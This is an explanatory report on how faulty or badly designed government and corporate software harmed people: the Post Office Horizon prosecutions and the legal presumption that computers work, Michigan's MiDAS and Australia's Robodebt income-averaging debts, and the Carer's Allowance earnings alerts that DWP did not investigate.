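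Subpostmasters also had no direct access to the detailed transaction records. Early in 2012 a subpostmaster reported a £300 shortfall and suspected a faulty counter. Fujitsu found no system error and thought the shortfall was genuine, and it may well have been right. When she raised it again eight months later, Fujitsu told the Post Office that any further investigation would require a formal request for data from the audit server. The subpostmaster had to pay the shortfall but could not order this check herself, and Fujitsu has no record that the Post Office ever requested the data.

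Lee Castleton had the same difficulty in court. He took over a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, in 2003 and began to see large shortfalls early the next year. He called the helplines 91 times. The Post Office suspended him and sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In January 2007 the High Court held that he had to prove the accounts were wrong because he had signed them. It also found that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 as well as the debt, and went bankrupt.

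One of the Post Office's witnesses at Castleton's trial was a Fujitsu support specialist who had looked into his case and found no fault. In February 2006, ten months before the trial, she had written to a colleague that the Riposte problem behind the Callendar Square fault had existed for years and "affects a number of sites most weeks". Castleton did not have that message or the log of known errors. After the trial, the specialist told colleagues that Fujitsu had failed to disclose all the relevant evidence.

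The Callendar Square fault may not have caused Castleton's shortfalls, which arose in early 2004, when the nightly reports were still running and should have picked up a duplicated transfer. But a judge deciding whether Horizon was reliable would have wanted to know that one of its faults was affecting several branches a week. Without that evidence, the judge could take Castleton's 91 calls as excuses for bad bookkeeping.

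Criminal courts also lacked information about Horizon's faults. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that a Fujitsu engineer had known about faults in the system but had not mentioned them in statements for its prosecutions. The Post Office prosecuted most of these cases itself, so it had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence. It did not disclose Clarke's advice to convicted subpostmasters until 2020. According to Public Law Project, a legal charity, the Post Office also dismissed serious concerns from Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired to examine Horizon. A Post Office investigator later told the public inquiry that he was not "technically minded" enough to question the software.

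### The 2019 judgments and the public inquiry

A lawsuit by 555 people, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, finally brought the evidence into court. As a group they could afford lawyers and a computer expert, and they obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its incident records.

The first of Fraser's two main judgments in *Bates v Post Office*, in March 2019, concerned the contracts. He held that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith, and that under the older contract it had to prove that a shortfall was a real loss they were responsible for. This reversed the burden of proof that had ruined Castleton.

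In December 2019 Fraser ruled that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust", and that Horizon Online had also contained a significant number of faults in its early years. Both versions could create false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

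The Post Office settled the case that month for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that overturned hundreds more at once. The Act did not require each person to prove their innocence, so it probably also cleared some who had stolen money. Ministers accepted this in order to clear everyone else without years of further delay.

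The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report on 8 July 2025. The volume covers the effects on victims and compensation, for which about 10,000 people were eligible. It concludes that senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that Legacy Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). At least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal, although Williams did not find that Horizon definitely caused each death.

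The other five volumes will cover events from Horizon's origins to 2026, including who knew about the faults and when. On 8 July, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that they were still "some months away". He plans to publish them together and must first give anyone he criticises a chance to respond. The volumes had not appeared by the start of December 2026. Police said on 30 November that their criminal investigation was focusing on 15 suspects.

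### The presumption that computers work

English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which made the Post Office's task in court easier. Until 2000, criminal courts applied nearly the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party could rely on a computer-generated document only if it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate.

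In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. The repeal took effect in 2000, a few months after Horizon began to reach branches. It left in place an older common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" (quoted in Green, *Computer says guilty*, 2023). If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the software has to prove that it was working, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

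The main argument for the presumption is practical. Almost every prosecution now includes digital evidence, and section 69 could today cover text messages, emails and social media posts as well as accounting software. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the ministry's view that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device was working could slow down cases. The presumption also means that courts don't have to hear the same technical evidence about breathalysers or speed cameras thousands of times.

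The Law Commission also relied on the idea that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from people entering the wrong data. The Halifax's manager had made a similar assumption about cash machines. Horizon is strong evidence against this idea. Staff at Callendar Square had entered the right amount, and the screen did not show that the software would count it twice.

Critics also point out that a defendant needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and that the other side usually holds that evidence. Castleton could count his cash and call the helpline, but he could not search Fujitsu's records for other branches with the same problem. The barrister Stephen Mason has campaigned against the presumption for more than a decade, according to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*.

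Horizon's excellent average record is also weak evidence about any one case, because a court sees only the branches where something has gone wrong. Six million transactions a day is about 1.8 billion in a year of 300 working days. Suppose that Horizon created one large false shortfall in every 100 million transactions. Any given transaction would almost certainly be correct, but there would still be 18 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters caused another 18, half of the people with a large shortfall would be innocent. These rates are invented, but the point holds for any system of this size.

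Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters, however. It applied only to criminal trials, so it would not have helped Castleton. It was also fairly easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, reported in 1993, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Section 69 was also in force when magistrates convicted John Munden, the police constable who disputed his cash-machine withdrawals. A Fujitsu employee could probably have told a court in good faith that Horizon was operating properly. To challenge that, the defence would have needed access to the log of known errors, which section 69 did not guarantee.

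The government has said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court but could help defendants question the evidence, according to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*. Green argues that the presumption makes the Post Office's decision-makers more culpable, because they knew or should have known how hard it would be for defendants to fight back.

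Ministers have moved slowly. In December 2024 a peer proposed ending the presumption and said 25 years was too long for the law to assert something "patently false". Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, pointed out that the minister responding had backed a similar amendment in opposition that April, according to Parallel Parliament (2024). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence that ran until 15 April. One critic in the Lords called it "a backward step" because campaigners had already given the government a proposal, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records.

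The ministry wants any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI, but not evidence that a device only records. The rule would cover accounting systems such as Horizon, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. This distinction may be hard to apply, because Horizon both recorded what staff entered at the counter and generated the balances, and the fault at Callendar Square began in the recording.

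The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, from academics, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date. It proposes three levels of scrutiny for different kinds of software, with more of the burden of proof on the party relying on the evidence. This would answer the practical objection better than a return to section 69, because courts would not have to examine a text message as closely as an accounting system.

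In February 2026 the House of Lords debated another amendment, which would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence. The legal charity JUSTICE supported it in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has since talked of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. But in September 2026, 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

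## Income averaging: false fraud findings in Michigan and false debts in Australia

Horizon created false shortfalls because its software did not work as its designers intended. Two benefit systems, one in Michigan and one in Australia, worked largely as intended but applied a bad rule. Both used income averaging, which divides a person's pay over a long period evenly and treats the result as what the person earned in each week or fortnight. Testing whether the software followed its rules would not have exposed this error.

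### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, and spends the other half on benefits with no pay. Their income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully declared no income while on benefits, but by this calculation they were earning $1,000 a fortnight and hiding it.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Say the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and the government deducts 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $200. Someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight would lose (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = $400. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, averaging produces a false overpayment of $5,200, although the person was entitled to all of the $7,800 they received.

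Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady, but it can hide a real overpayment when pay varies. Under the same rules, someone who is on benefits all year, earns $400 every other fortnight and declares none of it receives $1,300 too much. Averaging finds no debt, because their average of $200 a fortnight is too low to reduce the benefit.

A yearly total can therefore give an official a reason to ask questions, but it can't show when the person worked. That takes payslips or an employer's records. The method is also least reliable for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year. (Averaging irregular pay also caused trouble in Britain's Carer's Allowance.)

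### MiDAS: guilty unless you reply

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, on 1 October 2013 and used it to make fully automatic fraud findings until August 2015. The fullest description of the system is in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in a lawsuit by five claimants. A contractor had recommended automation partly because the agency's staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they saw as too harsh. That reluctance may have let some fraud through, but it also helped prevent false findings of fraud.

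MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers for a weekly breakdown. If an employer didn't provide one, MiDAS spread the wages equally over the quarter's 13 weeks. Anyone who had worked for part of the quarter and claimed benefits for the rest then appeared to have worked and claimed at the same time. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed wages of $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency calculated that it had overpaid her by $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case is an example of how the agency used averaging to calculate a debt, but the identical weekly figures don't establish whether she owed it.

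After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Three of the eight possible answers to the second question automatically led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had denied lying. One was "I needed the money", although most people who are entitled to unemployment benefits also need the money. The other two were that somebody else had filed the claim or had reported on the claimant's behalf.

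Claimants who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, were found guilty by default. Many had no reason to expect a letter, because MiDAS went back six years and sent letters to people whose benefits had ended long before. Those who had chosen electronic contact got an email asking them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. When letters came back undelivered, MiDAS kept using the same address. Claimants were sometimes careless too. The account of Patti Jo Cahoo, another of the five, was opened 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding against her, and she admitted regularly deleting the agency's emails.

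A claimant found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty. For a first finding, the penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and four times if it was $500 or more. An increase in the alleged overpayment from $499 to $500 therefore raised the total owed from $1,497 to $2,500. Interest ran at 1% a month. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS sent the tax authorities a request for the claimant's refunds, and the agency could then take money from the claimant's wages.

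The fund that received these penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Some of the money presumably came from people who had committed fraud. The legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Until somebody challenged it, a false accusation did the agency no harm and looked like a success.

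### What the reviews found

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its findings from the MiDAS period. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the interim figures for cases with some staff involvement, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

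| Date | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Some of the fully automatic cases | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 cases with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | 40,195 cases that the computer resolved | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | 22,589 cases that the computer referred to an investigator | 44% |

According to the final figures, reviewers reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

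The agency also said that most of the people it had cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. This claim suited the agency, but the distinction matters because Michigan law requires intent for fraud, and MiDAS had no way to judge intent. Somebody who misunderstood a form might have to repay $600 but not owe the $2,400 fraud penalty.

By May 2017, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement. Reviewers reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. So in many of these cases, nobody established whether the person owed anything.

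The 85% and 44% figures are unreliable estimates of the computer's error rate without and with human help. Staff could make findings by applying the same decision rules as MiDAS, which would lead them to the same wrong answers. The two groups of cases also differed. Reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a claimant's failure to reply, and the US Department of Labor had reported that most of the fraud cases it examined were automatic findings of this kind.

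That difference could explain the whole gap. Suppose reviewers reversed 44% of findings where the claimant had replied, whether the computer or an investigator made them, and all findings where the claimant had not. If 73% of the computer's findings and none of the investigators' were based on a failure to reply, reviewers would have reversed 44% of the investigators' findings and 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.44, or 85%, of the computer's. The agency did not publish how many findings of each kind were actually based on a failure to reply.

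The reported split between automatic and human decisions also varied. In May 2017 the agency classified roughly 28,000 cases as involving staff, but the final count has only 22,589 that went to an investigator. The computer resolved 64% of the cases in the final review, but the agency estimated that only 14.8% of its findings might count as automatic as claimants who had sued it used the term.

So the reviews can't show how much human involvement helped, but they do show that a great many errors remained despite it. That involvement was sometimes very slight. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee opened the files on 29 December 2014, and an automatic process closed them about four hours later. An employee nevertheless swore that she had decided his case on the information she "would have had" at the time.

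### Who exposed the errors in Michigan

Individual appeals exposed little of the problem, resolving only 4,955 of the fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Many claimants learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal. In April 2015 the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal organisation, and other plaintiffs sued state officials over the fraud findings in *Zynda v. Arwood*. The center took hundreds of calls from people who said they had been falsely accused, according to Metro Times. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) recounts a local television station's reporting on innocent people facing large fines.

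The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015. FindLaw's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, another ruling in Cahoo's case, includes her evidence that staff had alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, a Labor Department official told her that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" on the regulations and found no such limit. In November, the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken federal law.

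Moffet-Massey argued in her defence that automatic findings were unprecedented, that nobody at the agency had reason to think they were prohibited, and that she knew of no "issues" with MiDAS beyond the occasional hiccup. Her claim not to have known of problems is hard to accept for the period after the staff alerts, given her own account of the shutdown. She also received updates on the project every week or two, and the press coverage was unfavourable. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear whether he gave it to Moffet-Massey or to her predecessor. He is a less convincing dissenter because he also drafted the agency's later letter defending automatic findings.

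State auditors reported on MiDAS in 2016, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review of every case. Under the *Zynda* settlement of February 2017, the agency agreed to re-examine the fraud findings. On 4 January it had asked a bankruptcy court not to discharge Cahoo's debt because of her alleged fraud, but about a month later its own reviewers overturned the finding.

### The Bauserman case

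The *Zynda* settlement dealt with the findings, and a separate lawsuit sought damages for the people whose money Michigan had taken. The agency told the lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed online in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, three weeks after he sued, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

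The state argued that Bauserman had missed the six-month deadline for claims, and an appeal court agreed in 2017. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the six months ran from the day the state took the money, so Bauserman and a second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, had met the deadline, but a third had not. In 2022 the court ruled by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of breach of the Michigan constitution. Two dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case.

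Michigan agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared the money, which averages $6,250 each before any legal fees. They were a small part of the roughly 40,000 people whom the agency acknowledged accusing wrongly. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that only some of the accused had paid or lost a tax refund without a chance to defend themselves. The 2019 ruling on deadlines excluded others.

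In Cahoo's case, the federal judge saw "strong evidence" that MiDAS failed basic standards of fairness, but refused to let five people sue on behalf of about 67,000. Some claimants had received confusing notices, others had received none, and averaging had harmed only some of them. Because its faults affected people differently, MiDAS was harder to challenge as a whole than a system with a single fault would have been.

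Michigan later made the opposite mistake and paid many people without checking their claims. During the pandemic, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay claims faster. State auditors estimated that it paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible, according to Bridge Michigan. Not all of that was fraud, and removing the controls did not cause all of it.

### Robodebt: how recipients came to do the investigating

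Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, began in 2015. Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, took a person's annual income from the tax office and averaged it across the year's fortnights. If the average didn't match what the person had declared, and they didn't respond to a request for information, Centrelink raised a debt, according to Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*.

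To prove such a debt, an official would have needed the person's actual pay for each fortnight. Collecting those records takes time, and the government wanted to pursue far more cases than its staff could investigate. It hoped to save A$4.77 billion, according to Moynihan's *Robodebt* (sums in the rest of this section are also in Australian dollars). Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the records instead. Some debts were old, and a 2016 change in the law had removed a six-year limit on recovering them, so a person might need payslips from an employer they had left long before.

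Robodebt required people to disprove their debts, the reverse of the American rule for disputed cash-machine withdrawals, and made this hard to do. The letters did not explain how Centrelink had calculated the debt or which period it covered, and they gave no phone number. People had to reply through a website, where they found a long legal document with a "Next" button at the bottom. Text at the end said that clicking the button meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it. Many people clicked it expecting to find out how to object.

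Centrelink also treated silence as agreement that the averaged income was right. After several unanswered notices, it registered the debt, took any tax refund and passed the rest to private collectors. A badly delivered letter could therefore leave someone with a debt based on an estimate that their reply would have tested.

Ministers presented the scheme as a campaign against cheats. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, said on television, "We will find you, we will track you down". But a mistaken declaration is not fraud, and many people who received letters had made no mistake. Some sold their cars or borrowed money to pay. Moynihan links at least two suicides to the scheme.

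Compliance officers raised the problem in early 2016, in conversation, in writing and through whistleblowing procedures, but their managers dismissed the warnings. In December that year the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, asked the government to suspend the scheme. Two Senate inquiries followed. But Robodebt's managers measured its success by gross savings, which counted false debts the same as real ones.

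### The lawyers, the Ombudsman and the tribunal

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined why the ordinary checks on government had not stopped Robodebt. Lawyers were the earliest check, and Shorten told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that they had initially advised that the plan did not comply with the legislation. Shorten was a minister in the government that replaced Robodebt's creators, so he had a political interest, but later findings support him on this point.

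The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy. In 2015 Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the proposal for the Cabinet. He knew of Social Services' 2014 advice, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. Ministers therefore approved the scheme based on a misleading submission.

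Departments could also leave unwelcome legal advice in draft. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record their reasons for not doing so. It also wanted proposals sent to ministers to include any advice on whether the law would need to change. These rules would leave a record that an auditor or a new manager could find.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry in 2017. An ombudsman relies heavily on documents and answers from the department it investigates. Serena Wilson, a public servant, intentionally misled this inquiry, and the scheme continued after it ended. The Royal Commission proposed legally requiring public servants to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and strengthening the Ombudsman's power to demand information.

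The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals from individual recipients, gave the clearest warnings. From 2016 it issued a series of decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging. The Royal Commission found that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so Social Services avoided the publicity.

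This let a department that lost a case control whether anyone else heard about it. A recipient who had won had no reason to appeal, and usually no way to know that others had won on the same grounds. Giving up one person's debt cost the department little, while a public ruling could have threatened all the other debts. The water company clerk at the start of this report, who refunds £6 and closes the case, also keeps other customers from learning of the error, but without intending to.

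It is less clear whether officials planned it that way. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 tribunal ruling that robodebts were not legally enforceable. That looks more like neglect than strategy. The Royal Commission recommended that someone identify important tribunal decisions and show them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

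The government had also abolished the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitored how officials applied administrative law. Crikey argues that the council could have raised the alarm. It might have, but it would first have had to learn of unpublished decisions.

### What Robodebt cost, and who answered for it

Katherine Prygodicz, a recipient who had twice been pursued for a debt of more than $14,000, launched a class action in November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful around the same time, and the government ended it in 2020. Moynihan reports that nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people whom the settlement left out.

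In November 2020 the government agreed to repay $751 million that it had collected unlawfully, plus $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Lawyers for the recipients reopened the case in 2024 because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A judge approved the new settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of $3,800 each. In September the government expected to pay them before the end of 2026.

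SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The government paid out or agreed to pay well under that. Most of the rest is probably debts it cancelled, which was money it was never owed.

The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, condemned "dishonesty and collusion" behind the scheme, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In March 2026, the anti-corruption commission published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the law bars criminal courts from hearing some of their key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak.

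One of the four was Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission accepted that he had not realised the advice was misleading, and blamed the departments for that. The investigators who cleared him looked only for corruption in specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. They did not examine whether ministers should have noticed that tribunals, welfare groups and Centrelink's own staff kept reporting the same fault.

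### Why the warnings failed

Michigan stopped its automatic findings after 22 months, while Robodebt lasted more than four years. Staff in both places told their managers the system was wrong. In Michigan the director acted, perhaps because claimants had already sued and federal officials had begun asking questions. In Australia, managers who accepted the warnings would have had to give up savings the government had already announced.

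Information also failed to get through at different points in the two schemes. In Michigan, much of it never passed between the agency and claimants. Claimants missed the questionnaires, and the system treated their silence as evidence of guilt, so the agency did not get replies that might have exposed the system's mistakes. Australian officials had legal advice before the scheme began and tribunal decisions from its second year, but the people who understood these either withheld them or could not make anyone act.

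Monash Lens suggests that people trusted Robodebt partly because of automation bias, since a computer's answer seems certain. This may explain why some junior staff and recipients accepted the debts. It is a poor explanation for the conduct of Withnell and Wilson, who misled other officials, and better training in how to question a computer would have made little difference to them.

In both Michigan and Australia, many people who appealed individually won, but the averaging rule stayed in force for everyone else. The larger lawsuits could challenge the rule itself, but they were slow and needed plaintiffs who had noticed the error, could find a lawyer and were willing to spend years fighting a debt they did not owe.

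## Carer's Allowance: alerts that were not investigated

Officials in Michigan and Australia averaged people's income because they had no record of what each person earned each week. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) received up-to-date pay data for most carers with jobs, and an automatic system alerted it when a carer seemed to have earned too much. For years, its staff investigated only about half of those alerts. Meanwhile, carers who thought they were following the rules built up debts of thousands of pounds.

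### How £1 can cost £4,300

Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. In 2025/26 it paid £83.30 a week, and a claimant could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. The limit is a rough check that claimants have enough time to care, although someone with a higher hourly wage reaches it after fewer hours. Anyone who earns a penny over the limit loses the whole week's payment. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025), which the government commissioned, calls this a cliff edge.

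Suppose a carer earns £197 a week, £1 over the limit, for a year. They have earned £52 too much, and they owe 52 × £83.30 = £4,331.60. After 18 months they owe £6,497. DWP often adds a £50 penalty for failing to report the change. If it had contacted the carer after four weeks, the debt would have been £333, and the carer could have got back under the limit by working about five minutes less each week.

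Sayce describes a real case with an even smaller excess. A woman working 15 hours a week at the minimum wage went 15p a week over the earnings limit when the wage rose by 4.9% and the limit by only 2.5%. By the time DWP identified the overpayment, she had earned less than £5 too much in total but owed more than £2,000. The government has since tied the limit to 16 hours' pay at the minimum wage, which should prevent most cases like hers.

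### What happened to an alert

Employers send pay data to HMRC, the tax authority, every time they pay someone. In autumn 2018 DWP began using a system called the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service to check carers' earnings against this data. The system discards alerts about people who have no current claim or whose pay is under the limit, and puts the rest in a queue for staff. Staff have to check each case because the carer may already have reported the change, or may have expenses that bring their earnings under the limit. In 2022/23 staff investigated 50,000 alerts and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600 cases, or 25%.

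According to Sayce, drawing on National Audit Office reports, staff investigated around 50% of alerts in every year from 2020/21 to 2023/24. That implies that roughly 100,000 alerts arrived in 2022/23 and staff did not investigate about 50,000 of them. This was still an improvement on 2016 to 2018, when an earlier system flagged an average of 3,220 cases a month that merited investigation and DWP asked its staff to investigate 380, or 12%.

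An algorithm decided which alerts staff saw first. It was supposed to put those most likely to change a carer's payments at the top, but it used only the type of alert and how often the carer was paid, not how far the carer was over the limit. The system deleted an alert after 187 days unless another arrived about the same carer, which restarted the 187 days. A carer who went over the limit every month could therefore stay in the queue for years without reaching the top, and Sayce heard of one alert that had been there for more than five years. The deletions may also have stopped the queue from growing large enough to worry managers.

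The ranking doesn't seem to have worked well. In 2024/25 staff investigated 76% of alerts, and 29% of the investigations found or prevented an overpayment. The year before, they investigated about half, and the figure was 30%. If the rate for the top-ranked half was 30% again, the rate for the extra alerts must have been about 27%. So the alerts that staff had not been investigating were probably almost as likely to help them find or prevent an overpayment as the ones they had.

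### Why half the alerts were enough

DWP had justified the system to the Treasury on the grounds that it would save more than it cost. In its business case, DWP requested enough staff to process 50% of the alerts and set a target for savings from recovering or preventing overpayments. In 2024 DWP's most senior official asked the government's internal auditors why staff investigated only about half of the alerts. The auditors found that investigating half was enough to meet the savings target.

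An invented example shows how a department can meet such a target while debts keep growing. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive in a year, and 250 of them concern carers who are being overpaid. Staff investigate 500 alerts and find 125 of those carers. If each discovery recovers £1,000 and prevents another £1,000 of overpayments, the department saves £250,000. If that was the target, the department has met it. The other 125 carers are still being overpaid, and if they earn over the limit every week, they build up another £541,000 of debt between them in a year. The department doesn't subtract this debt from its savings. If staff reach those carers the following year, the recoveries will look better because the debts have grown.

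Sayce's account suggests neglect more than a plan to let debts grow. DWP's fraud and error staff led the project, with little involvement from the people responsible for Carer's Allowance policy, and the business case did not consider the effect on carers. Investigating only half the alerts was also hard to justify as a way to save money. If the remaining alerts were nearly as productive as those investigated, most were probably worth investigating too.

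In 2019, however, DWP's most senior official had told MPs that the system would "give that alert straight away", and DWP said it had allocated enough staff to make the best use of it. Many carers knew that DWP could see their pay and assumed it would contact them if anything was wrong. When they heard nothing, they concluded that they were within the rules.

### How long the debts ran

Most of the overpayments DWP found lasted a fairly short time. The average fell from £1,471 in 2019/20 to £988 in 2023/24, which is about three months of payments. But in 2023/24 DWP found 3,386 overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000, which takes about two and a half years to build up. These figures cover overpayments from all causes, though earnings over the limit caused more than half of the cases DWP passed on for debt recovery. When staff investigated an alert, they could check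 the carer's pay as far back as 2019, so a single payslip could lead to a bill covering several years of overpayments.

Carers' total debt to DWP from overpayments rose from £150 million in 2018/19 to £250 million in 2023/24, and the number of people in debt rose by 71% to 136,730. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, since the total includes only overpayments that somebody has found. Sayce's estimate that one in five carers with jobs had an earnings-related overpayment between 2019 and 2024 also includes only the cases that DWP found, at a time when it was not investigating about half the alerts.

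Some of these debts should have been much smaller or should not have existed. About two-thirds of people on Carer's Allowance also claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) deducts every pound of Carer's Allowance from it. If someone claiming both was not entitled to Carer's Allowance, DWP had usually underpaid their Universal Credit by up to the same amount. The two computer systems are not connected, so DWP could demand the overpayment back without paying the Universal Credit it owed. DWP will not offset the two amounts automatically until 2027/28 at the earliest, according to its *Government Response to the Independent Review*.

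### A separate failure: the averaging guidance

Unlike the false debts in Michigan and Australia, which came from averaging people's pay, those in Britain came from a failure to average it. Regulations from 1996 allow officials to average a carer's fluctuating earnings. If the carer's work follows a regular cycle, the average covers one full cycle. Otherwise it covers five weeks, or another period that gives a more accurate result.

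DWP interpreted a 2012 tribunal decision to mean that it could average future earnings but not past ones. In March 2020 it issued internal guidance so restrictive that some staff told Sayce they had never had a case that qualified for averaging. The team handling the alerts did not routinely average earnings. DWP never published this guidance. Its website told carers that it might average their earnings, and many assumed it would do so over a year.

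The two failures affected carers differently, as these examples show. Both use the 2025/26 rates.

| | Carer A | Carer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings | £197 every week | £180 and £210 in alternate weeks |
| Average | £197 | £195 |
| Debt after a year without averaging | £4,332 | £2,166 |
| Debt after a year with averaging over two weeks | £4,332 | None |

Carer A was over the limit, and a prompt investigation would have kept the debt small. Carer B should have owed nothing. If staff had investigated B's alert promptly but followed the faulty guidance, they would still have created a false debt, but a smaller one.

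Sayce recommended cancelling debts that resulted from the averaging rules or from unclear rules on expenses, but she did not recommend cancelling a debt just because DWP had ignored an alert, since carers still had a duty to report their earnings. Under her proposals, Carer A would have to repay everything, even if an alert had been in the queue for the whole year.

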